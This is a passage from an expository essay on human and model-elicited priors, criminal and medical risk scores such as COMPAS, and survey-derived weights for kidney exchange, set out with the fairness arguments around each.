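We can look up who is right about dog breeds. But a lender's records might show who repaid late and not how they earned their money. One z could be "people who repay late are careless", and another "people who repay late have irregular wages". Both might fit the records equally well, but they suggest different treatment for a careful freelancer. Someone who has always had a salary may find the first z more plausible than someone who has worked shifts would, and they would partly be disagreeing about whether late payers deserve blame.

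The scheme has an advantage here because z is written down, so the freelancer could object to the sentence about carelessness and ask the lender to rerun the search with other judges.

The procedure does not determine who the judges should be. Christiano writes of "the human", and suggests that researchers studying the technical difficulties can treat this person as a source of reasonable priors. That is a fair simplification for research on whether the search can work. In a deployed system, whoever hires the judges would choose the prior, and the people the system makes predictions about might have no part in that choice.

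### Texts too long to read

A few pages might be enough for z to cover dog breeds, but it might have to be more like a library to compete with a network that has learned from billions of examples. Christiano suggested that another model could produce the relevant passages on request. This could work for labelling, because someone looking at a wolf-like dog needs only the entries on similar dogs.

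Judging whether the whole library is plausible is much harder. If it made 1,000 independent claims and each was 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 23,000. Real claims also depend on each other in ways that a reader who checks a few at a time can miss. Any two of the claims "Ann is older than Bob", "Bob is older than Cem" and "Cem is older than Ann" are plausible together, but all three can't be true.

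Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Instructions that let a blind person identify a husky from a list of pixel values would be enormously long. Barnes therefore considered making z a neural network with notes on what each part detects, such as ears or a fluffy coat. People could then use the network's ability to recognize images without describing how it works. But the notes might be wrong. Labelling the snow detector "husky detector" would fit the training photographs perfectly. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to notice that this detector responds even when the ear and coat detectors do not.

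About a year after the original post, Christiano wrote that z would probably have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. His main reservation was that this seemed really hard. If z has to take that form, the scheme depends on people understanding the inside of a network, and avoiding that was much of its purpose.

### Persuasive but false

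A search for plausible texts will also find texts that only sound plausible. The data help somewhat, because a text z scores lower if it leads people to the wrong labels. But a false claim about situations that never occur in the training data doesn't lower the score, and people often judge such claims poorly, which is one reason we do experiments.

Christiano proposes helping the judges through amplification or debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and AI assistants work on them. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Either method might expose a false claim in a text too long for anyone to read in full. But the scheme then depends on these methods working, and Christiano said in 2020 that it remained to be seen whether they would.

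Defenders can also reply that there is no better source for a prior than human judgment. If people with good assistance decide that the network's prior is better than their own, they can adopt it. This is a good answer to the objection that human judgment is unreliable. It helps the freelancer less, because the people who were asked still decide which prior is better.

Commenters on Christiano's post raised a separate problem with the final, imitating model. Suppose it trains on N human answers and then gives 10N answers of its own, with a 1 in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme only guarantees good behaviour on average and that rare failures need a separate solution. He argued that the scheme still helps, because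 without it nobody would know which answers were good.

### Tests of the parts

No well-known work has run the whole scheme, but researchers have tested parts of it. The closest test is *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which describes a system that learns concepts from a few examples by considering hypotheses written in ordinary language. The system translates each hypothesis into code to check how well it fits the examples, and its developers adjusted the prior over hypotheses until the results matched people's judgments. The people never had to write or assess a hypothesis. The paper shows that a prior over sentences can be fitted to human judgments, at least for small concepts, but it doesn't show whether people can judge a long z, which the original scheme requires them to do.

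Some evidence also supports training models to imitate human judgments. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested language models on a rule-learning task, comparing those tuned on people's answers with those tuned on the correct answers. The models tuned on people's answers matched human learning better, including its peaks and troughs. A model can therefore learn how people reach conclusions as well as which conclusions are right, though it will presumably learn people's mistakes too.

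### Finding the priors that language models already have

A cheaper option is to get plausibility estimates from a language model. *LaMPP* (2023) did this for systems that perceive and act. It queried a language model for the plausibility of different arrangements, such as what a room might contain, and used the resulting probabilities as the prior. It would help to know what assumptions a model's estimates tend to reflect before relying on them.

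Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. In their illustration, they ask a model what age a random 20-year-old man might reach, and it predicts 65. They then pick a random age between 1 and 65, here 51, and ask the same question about a man of that age. The new answer, 78, sets the range for the next random age, and so on. Each question carries only a little information from the one before, so the starting age gradually stops mattering and the answers come to reflect the model's own expectations.

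The mathematics behind this is exact for an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule and picks each answer with the probability that the evidence and prior give it. After enough rounds, that reasoner's answers follow the prior. The method assumes that a language model is close enough to this ideal.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 on several kinds of question where psychologists had already measured human priors, including the strength of causes, the bias of a coin, and everyday quantities such as film takings, poem lengths and cake baking times. For the everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, although Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human data were available only as graphs. The biggest difference was in estimates of how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate this because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers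 were more accurate.

They also checked whether the prior they had found could predict GPT-4's other judgments about causes. For causes that made an effect more likely, predictions based on this prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevented an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with the prior they had found (0.27) than with the uniform prior (0.26). The prior they had found did have some predictive value, but on these tests it was only a small improvement over the uniform prior.

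They then asked about events with no known human prior. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

### A false prior

In the coin task, GPT-4's chains mostly ended near 0% or 100% heads, as human chains also tend to, which would mean that it expects coins to be almost completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a model simply repeats the frequency it sees. Given 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100, and the computer then simulates ten flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads. Eventually all ten flips come up the same, and the chain stays at 0% or 100% from then on, even though the model has no prior expectation that coins are biased.

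They test this by changing the starting point. A chain that reveals a real prior should end up in the same place wherever it begins. A model that only repeats frequencies would end at all heads 70% of the time if it started from 7 heads, and 20% of the time from 2.

GPT-4o mini behaved like the frequency-repeater, while the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around a fair coin instead. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other extreme. On life expectancy, every model reached similar answers wherever it started. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so it is unclear whether its coin prior is real, but the lifespan results look much more reliable.

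### Priors about people

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used the same method on a question closer to what people deserve. In the Trust Game, player A sends some of $10 to player B. The experimenter triples the amount, and B decides how much to give back. The researchers showed 20 models the results of five earlier games and asked what share B would return in the next one. They ran 270 chains per model from nine different starting points and confirmed that the chains converged, which largely answers Cui and Yu's objection.

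People return about 37% on average. GPT-4.1's prior was closest to the human one, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. Qwen2.5-72B's prior had two peaks, as if there were two types of player. Replacing one model with another therefore changes the prior, even when the question stays the same.

The researchers then told GPT-4.1 who player A was. Its average predicted return ranged from about 30% to 45%, depending on the person. A simple formula, which they fitted to four invented characters, explained 81% of this variation:

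return = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086(W × C)

W is how warm the person seems and C is how competent, each on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 rated Elon Musk at 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, which gives a predicted return of 30%. It rated Mahatma Gandhi at 0.95 and 0.90, which gives 43%. Competence adds very little unless the person also seems warm.

Yan and colleagues suggest that people may make similar distinctions, but did not ask people about these characters. The predictions are also about what B will do, not what A deserves. Still, a system that used such predictions to decide how to treat someone would give less to people who come across as cold, and its users might never learn why.

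Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, infer models' priors without using chains. They gave three small models questions about people that did not contain enough information to answer, and used the probabilities of the possible answers to infer a prior over three options: the stereotype, its opposite and "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar overall bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it seldom favoured "unknown" and put substantial weight on both of the other answers. On religion, it mostly favoured "unknown" but gave more of the remaining weight to the stereotype than to its opposite. The researchers treat the prior as a summary of the models' behaviour and do not assume that the models reason by Bayes' rule.

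### When the question changes the prior

The way researchers ask for a judge's prior can change the answer, even though the prior is supposed to exist before anyone asks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that people and Claude gave higher priors when first asked how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, while GPT-4o gave lower ones. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), hints in the prompt about the shape of a pattern worked like a prior, improving the models' predictions when correct and misleading them when wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Kim (2026) asked nine open-weight models for probabilities over choices of travel, restaurants and products, and questions whether a language model has a single fixed prior.

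A model's stated prior may also differ from the one it uses to make predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024), a method for getting expert priors from language models, includes a way to check for this by inferring which prior would explain the model's predictions. Anyone using a model as a judge would need a similar check.

### If a model replaces the human judge

A model could assess far more of a long z than a person could, using few resources. Critics could ask it thousands of questions, which no human rater would tolerate. It may also judge some factual matters better than a person would, as GPT-4 did about the pharaohs.

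Christiano wanted to stop a network's unchosen prior from deciding how a system treats new cases, but using an off-the-shelf model as the judge brings such a prior back. Christiano's scheme also uses models to predict human verdicts, but those models learn from particular people, so someone can check the predictions with them. No identifiable group of people has endorsed a general language model's plausibility judgments, which include any value biases in its base model.

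Unusual views are also likely to get less weight when a model makes the judgments. Zhu and Griffiths note that GPT-4's priors often vary less than people's. A panel of human judges might include a sled driver or someone who has lived on irregular wages, but a hundred answers from one model may all be close to the common view.

Using a model doesn't remove the developers' own opinions from the prior either. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) used language models to supply priors for statistical predictions. The paper acknowledges that the direction of the effects came partly from the researchers, while the sizes and uncertainties came from the models. The researchers also saved the 50 answers behind each prior, because the name of a model is not enough to reproduce them. A lender that used a model to judge z could keep the same kind of record, which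 would give the freelancer something specific to challenge.

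## Risk scores in criminal justice and health care

Most of the scores that courts and hospitals use forecast what will happen to a person from base rates in past records, without giving reasons. Producing them doesn't require inferring anyone's preferences. But judges use these scores to help decide who goes to prison, and hospitals use them to help decide who gets extra care, so the scores still involve judgments about what people deserve and need, mostly through choices that look technical.

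### How to build a reoffending score

*Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) dates a Chicago parole tool to 1933. The tool sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests, and showed the parole board how often past members of each group had been rearrested. Newer tools weight each predictor to fit the records, but the inference is the same. If 40% of the people in the database who resemble you were rearrested within two years, your estimated risk is about 40%.

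The records come from police and courts, which see only some crime. Dancy (2024), in *Algorithms that predict crime are watching*, imagines a tool called CrimeBuster that learns from arrests because nobody can measure crime directly. Arrest rates may be high in a poor area only because police spend more time there, and CrimeBuster would then send police back to that area.

Next, someone has to choose the label, the event that the score predicts. The users' guide for COMPAS, the best-known American tool, defines the label as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Shoplifting then counts as much as robbery, and a fraudster who isn't caught counts as not having reoffended.

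Choosing the predictors can be openly political. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, notes that a 1927 parole tool included the nationality or race of the prisoner's father among its 21 factors. COMPAS does not use race, but its questionnaire asks whether the defendant's parents separated and whether a parent had a drug problem. Leaving out a predictor, such as sex, is also a choice. In Broward County, Florida, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. The company that sold COMPAS offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

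A probability decides nothing until someone sets a threshold. Let M be the harm of releasing a person who goes on to reoffend, and F the harm of detaining one who would not have. Detention does less expected harm than release when the probability of reoffending is above

F / (F + M)

A judge who thinks a needless detention is as bad as a mistaken release should detain defendants whose estimated risk is above 50%. A judge who thinks it is four times as bad should detain only those above 80%. Data about past defendants can't show which judge is right.

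### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Jorgensen notes that its maker, Northpointe, renamed itself Equivant in 2017. The tool ranks defendants from 1 to 10 against other offenders, so a 9 does not mean a 90% chance of reoffending. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated the risk scores that Broward County used when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and treated any score above "low" as a flag. The table gives their results for Black and White defendants, with overall accuracy calculated from their counts. The last column gives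 the value judgment behind wanting each figure to be equal for both groups.

| Measure | Black | White | Why it should be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged people who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% | A flag should be equally good grounds for detaining anyone |
| False positive rate: share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged | 45% | 23% | People who stay out of trouble should run the same risk of a mistaken flag |
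| False negative rate: share of people with a new arrest whom the score rated low | 28% | 48% | Undue leniency should not favour one group |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% | The tool should work equally well for everyone, with both kinds of mistake counting the same |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe accepted the error rates but replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Northpointe considered calibration sufficient for fairness.

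*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the share of people who reoffended within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed after correction, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds. The correction has a larger effect on precision, the share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest. With the corrected base rate and the same error rates, precision would be about 52%, compared with the 61% that ProPublica reported.

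### Why both sides could not be satisfied

An imperfect score cannot give both camps what they asked for when base rates differ between groups. Alexandra Chouldechova published a short formula for this conflict in 2017, soon after Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result.

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. If the score catches a share TPR (the true positive rate) of those reoffenders, it makes TPR · p · N correct flags. Precision, or PPV (positive predictive value), is the share of all flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying gives the number of mistaken flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) · N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

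FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and flags 70% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The score correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend. The score correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. To lower the false positive rate to 20% in the first group, which has the higher base rate, while keeping the same precision, the score would have to flag only 30% of that group's reoffenders.

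The Broward figures follow this pattern. By ProPublica's count, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had been as precise for White defendants as for Black defendants, and had caught the same share of reoffenders, the formula gives a White false positive rate of 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

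The gap could still reflect bias, because the base rates are calculated from arrests. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that biased charging could make the recorded rates differ even if Black and White offenders reoffended equally often. A score trained on such records could look perfectly calibrated because it would be checked against records with the same bias.

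### Is an unequal error rate unfair?

Lippert-Rasmussen applies Northpointe's defence to a hiring example. A position attracts 500 men, of whom 180 are qualified, and 500 women, of whom only 20 are, because past discrimination kept women from getting experience. A hiring committee judges applicants of either sex correctly 90% of the time. It approves 194 men, 84% of whom are qualified, and 66 women, 27% of whom are. The committee fails Northpointe's test because approved men and women are not equally likely to be qualified, yet few people would call it unfair to men. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that fairness does not require calibration, in hiring or in court, and that correcting unequal error rates could be fair in principle even if it reduced calibration.

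The philosopher Robert Long also objects to ProPublica's measure. He asks us to imagine that a wrongly flagged Black defendant had been White, with everything else the same. COMPAS does not use race, so the score would not have changed, and the defendant seems to have no grounds to complain about the higher error rate for Black defendants. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this argument forceful and argues that it counts equally against calibration. On this view, fairness concerns each person's chances, and both measures are at most warning signs of unfairness.

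Long's comparison works only if "everything else" can stay the same. A White defendant who behaved identically but lived under lighter policing might have had fewer arrests to enter into the questionnaire. Whether the Black defendant has a complaint then depends on how the arrest record came about, which none of the four measures in the table shows.

They also leave out what officials do with the score. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. In Virginia, for example, a 2016 study found that judges overrode 40% of the recommendations from the state's sentencing tool. They imprisoned 42% of the people it recommended for alternatives to prison, and did not imprison 23% of those it recommended for prison.

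### Use and regulation since 2016

Such scores still inform sentencing, security classification and parole around the world ten years after the dispute, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026). Developers rarely make public the variables that raise a person's score.

American law has mostly tried to regulate the tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting COMPAS but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) calls for a moratorium on any AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm.

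The European Union went further in February 2025, when its AI Act began to ban systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment based on facts about actual criminal activity remain legal. The Act classes many of them as high-risk, but the duties this will bring, such as documentation and human oversight, do not apply yet.

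### Punishment for what someone might do

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge then saw Zilly's COMPAS risk score, found it about as bad as it could be, and imposed two years in state prison.

Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024), in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports the extra year. In their example, police catch Hanlon speeding, and he will probably speed again. His tendency to speed does not make the trip he has just taken more dangerous. Nor does it show that he is more to blame for it, since the tendency might come from a brain lesion he doesn't know about. If punishment should match the seriousness of an offence, it should not depend on a forecast of reoffending.

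Someone who wants punishment only to prevent crime could be untroubled by this. Castro and colleagues answer with evidence, mainly a 2017 review by David Roodman, whose best estimate was that additional imprisonment in the United States has no net effect on crime. Prison stops people from offending outside while they are there, but seems to make them more likely to offend afterwards. Roodman's estimate is a good reason not to lengthen sentences in general, but a weaker reason not to hold only the people most likely to be violent, because an average over all prisoners could hide a benefit in that group.

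In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) proposes that legislators set a range of deserved sentences for each crime, such as one to five years for aggravated assault or three to ten for armed robbery. A board of experts would have to release prisoners at the bottom of the range unless a risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime. High-risk prisoners could be held longer, but not beyond the top of the range. Slobogin aims to empty prisons and cites an audit of three states, which estimated that about half of prisoners could go home if danger were the only reason to keep them.

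Slobogin argues that the ranges are wide because nobody knows exactly what a crime deserves. In a survey he ran with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, people's sentences for stealing a pie varied from nothing to four years, even without the most extreme answers. For an owner who let pit bulls escape and kill someone, they varied from one day to the death penalty.

Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025) rejects any use of prediction in punishment. It starts from negative retributivism, the view that only the guilty may be punished, and never more than they deserve. That limit alone does not defeat Slobogin's position, because if an assault can deserve up to five years, a court that gives one attacker two years and another four has stayed within the limit both times. Sabera's objection also depends on the claim that treating people as individuals means punishing them only for their own actions. On this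 view, two people who committed the same assault should serve the same time, and a forecast cannot justify a difference.

Slobogin's survey does not resolve this. Respondents disagreed about what the owner of the dogs deserves, but each of them could still insist that two owners who did the same thing deserve the same punishment. Uncertainty about the right sentence is a reason to be cautious about every sentence, and does not by itself justify giving sentences at the high end of the range to people who are predicted to be high-risk.

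The case for Slobogin's scheme is stronger if it replaces a system in which everyone serves five years, because releasing most people after one year then leaves nobody worse off. But the people who serve the other four years are held because of a forecast, and forecasts of violence have been poor. Only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged for violence in Broward County were arrested for a new violent crime within two years. A stricter threshold might improve on this, but a board that relied on such a tool would mostly be holding people who would not have been arrested for violence.

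### Risk factors that nobody chose

Factors that make a defendant less to blame can also increase their estimated risk. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for what they do. Yet COMPAS was about 2.5 times as likely to give a medium or high score to defendants under 25 as to middle-aged ones, even after ProPublica adjusted for criminal history and later offending. Virginia's tool would recommend prison for an offender solely because he was male, was under 21 and had one earlier conviction.

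Dancy thinks this is wrong even when the prediction is accurate. Financial stress, parental neglect and domestic violence can all raise a score, so a person can lose their liberty partly because of what other people did to them. Dancy argues that we have reason to want punishment to depend on how we behave when we have real options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. This standard is more demanding than asking whether someone could have acted differently in theory. For example, a teenager can choose friends only from the people nearby.

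Slobogin replies that the young man's age and sex are only evidence of what he will choose to do, just as being near the scene is evidence of what a suspect did, so the Virginia man would not go to prison *for* being young and male. Slobogin adds that leniency for the young also rests on status, since it means treating older people more harshly for their age.

Parole decisions differ from trials in whether the person being judged can rebut the evidence. A suspect who was near the scene can produce an alibi, because there is a fact about what happened. A prisoner cannot prove that he would have behaved well if the parole board had released him, and the board removes his chance to show it by keeping him in prison.

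Jorgensen takes a middle position, interpreting the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. On this view, crimes by people who resemble you don't weaken your claim against the state. A predictor is acceptable only if people can deliberately control it, if they know that officials use it, and if the benefits to them outweigh any burdens they can't avoid. Living in a high-crime area fails this test, as does having had an unstable childhood, but buying large amounts of a fertiliser used in explosives might pass.

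People may game a rule they know about, but Jorgensen argues that this matters only if they can easily drop the predictor and still commit the crime. When the two are closely linked, as with stockpiling explosives, avoiding the predictor also makes the crime harder. These conditions, however, rule out most current scores for bail and street crime. Sabera objects that even controllable factors are linked to uncontrollable ones, since someone who grew up in a poor, heavily policed area is more likely to have friends with arrest records.

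Restricting the predictors could make forecasts less accurate, and Slobogin expects a substantial loss if only past crimes remain. Jorgensen, however, cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which a rule using only age and number of earlier convictions did at least as well as COMPAS. COMPAS can use up to 137 features and gets about two-thirds of its predictions right. Questions about a defendant's parents therefore seem to add very little accuracy. Age, which defendants also don't choose, is harder to drop.

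### When cost stood in for need

Doctors use risk scores too, and some of these scores are open to the same objection. Dancy describes the Opioid Risk Tool, a short questionnaire that covers family history of substance abuse and, if the patient is female, sexual abuse in childhood. A yes makes a doctor less likely to prescribe her strong pain relief.

The best-known failure in health care involved a score meant to help patients. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations used a commercial score to find the patients who would benefit most. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, a convenient label because insurers already record every bill and sick people usually cost more.

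Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). At the large teaching hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The researchers had both scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could check whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

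At the cut-off score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race, but it underestimated Black patients' needs because they cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers that can keep insured patients from getting care, such as transport and time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

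The score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so it would have passed Northpointe's test. The unfairness came from the label, which counted a patient's need only to the extent that someone had paid to treat it. People who went without care therefore appeared healthier in the data than people who got it, and were less likely to be offered more. As a result, the programme could treat Black patients as if they mattered less even if nobody involved believed that.

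This problem was easier to resolve than the argument about punishment, since almost everyone agreed that the programme should serve the sickest patients, whether or not they were responsible for their illness. When the researchers trained a score to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. They also worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Training on a label that combined health with cost cut the disparity by 84%.

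Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through such tools. From May 2025, the rule required health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination.

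Counting chronic conditions is a better measure of need than adding up bills, but it still misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. A patient with untreated diabetes who has not seen a doctor for years could score as healthy by both measures.

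## Kidney allocation: learning which patient should come first

Researchers who study kidney transplants ask people directly whose claim should come first, which courts and hospitals rarely do. They describe two patients who need the same kidney, ask who should get it, and turn the answers into weights that a computer can use. Because the training data consists of judgments about who deserves treatment, those judgments are easier to examine than the ones inside a risk score.

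### From survey answers to a matching rule

Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. In the simplest trade, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient, and all the operations happen at the same time so that nobody can back out halfway. A large pool allows more combinations than a person could search, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Most exchanges also favour some patients through weights, which committees often set ad hoc.

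Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried getting the weights from members of the public. They first asked 100 people online to name four things about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age came up most, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 for, 5 against), followed by general health (44 for, 9 against). They kept these three and dropped the rest, including dependants (18 for, 5 against) and criminal record (9 for, 4 against).

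A second group of 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and everyone judged all 28. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. Here it gives each profile a weight w, which is the exponential of its utility when β = 1:

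P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the researchers set the most popular profile to 1:

| Patient | No other major health problem | Skin cancer in remission |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30, one drink a month | 1.000 | 0.236 |
| Age 30, five drinks a day | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| Age 70, one drink a month | 0.070 | 0.024 |
| Age 70, five drinks a day | 0.011 | 0.003 |

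Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the weights. It then chooses the solution with the highest total weight among those that achieve this number, so the weights only break ties. The researchers did not want the weights to reduce the number of transplants, because they had never asked anyone whether, for example, one light drinker should come before two heavy drinkers.

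They simulated five years of daily matching. With or without the weights, about 62% of pairs found a match. The ordinary algorithm matched every profile at roughly that rate, while the weighted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The weights mainly affected pairs that are already hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

### Two patients who differ only in drinking

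Suppose Nadia and Tom are both 30 and have no other major health problems. Before diagnosis, Nadia had one drink a month and Tom had five a day. Each has blood type O and a willing donor with type A. A third patient has type A and a donor with type O, but the patient's immune system would reject that donor's kidney. The third patient can swap donors with Nadia or Tom, but not both.

The ordinary algorithm's choice between the two trades depends on the details of the software. The weighted algorithm chooses Nadia because her weight is 1 and Tom's is 0.103. Tom goes back into the pool, and if another patient like Nadia arrives the next day, the algorithm will choose that patient over him too.

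According to the Bradley-Terry formula, about 91% of people would choose Nadia over Tom. The algorithm chooses her every time, and would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, so the tie-break discards most of the model's information about how strongly people favour one patient. Tom would likewise win every tie against a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank, though the weights imply that only about 60% of people would choose him. Freedman and colleagues confirmed that little beyond the order of the weights matters: when they replaced their weights with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, the matches hardly changed.

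The weight also doesn't show why people chose Nadia. The survey placed Tom's drinking before his diagnosis, because patients who drink afterwards cannot stay on the waiting list. Some people may have thought that he brought the illness on himself, which is a judgment about what he deserves. Others may have expected him to start drinking again and ruin the new kidney, which is a risk estimate. If Tom's doctors could show that he was very unlikely to relapse, only the second group would have a reason to change their minds, but his weight would stay at 0.103 whichever reason people had.

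One defence of the method is that an exchange has to break ties somehow, and nobody chose the software's arbitrary pick as a fair rule either. The weights are also public, so Tom could find the one that counted against him. Most defendants can't do that with a risk score. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using these weights. They think a real exchange would need to consult patients, donors and surgeons, and let the people making the judgments get expert advice.

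### What a forced choice hides

Everyone who took the survey had to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let 62 people flip a coin instead, and required another 60 to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

Treating these flips as abstentions, or as half a vote for each patient, does not reproduce the forced group's result. In that group, the less popular patient got 17% of the votes. In the other group, that patient gets 11% if the coin flips are dropped and 23% if they are split evenly. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to flip a coin would have split about 70 to 30 when forced to choose, which suggests that they leaned towards one patient but did not want to act on it.

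In a larger follow-up, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for this reluctance, such as the patients being too similar or both having a strong claim. No single explanation fit everyone. They also mention a pattern across their studies that applies directly to Tom. When two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people who must choose overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most people would rather flip a coin if they can. If a survey forces a choice and the tie-break then uses only the order, the patient who has four drinks would rank behind the other every time because of one drink a week.

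People also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people about the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

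People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the switching. Most of it happened when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The noisily rational model predicts this pattern, so the result partly supports the method. Averaging over hundreds of people should also greatly reduce the effect of the switching.

Inconsistency between sessions is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to model one person's values, such as a particular surgeon's. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement is statistical noise, since even models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%. But surveying the same surgeon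 a week later could still produce noticeably different weights.

### What people say when they explain themselves

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about their choices. Many of the interviewees' explanations do not fit a model that gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up.

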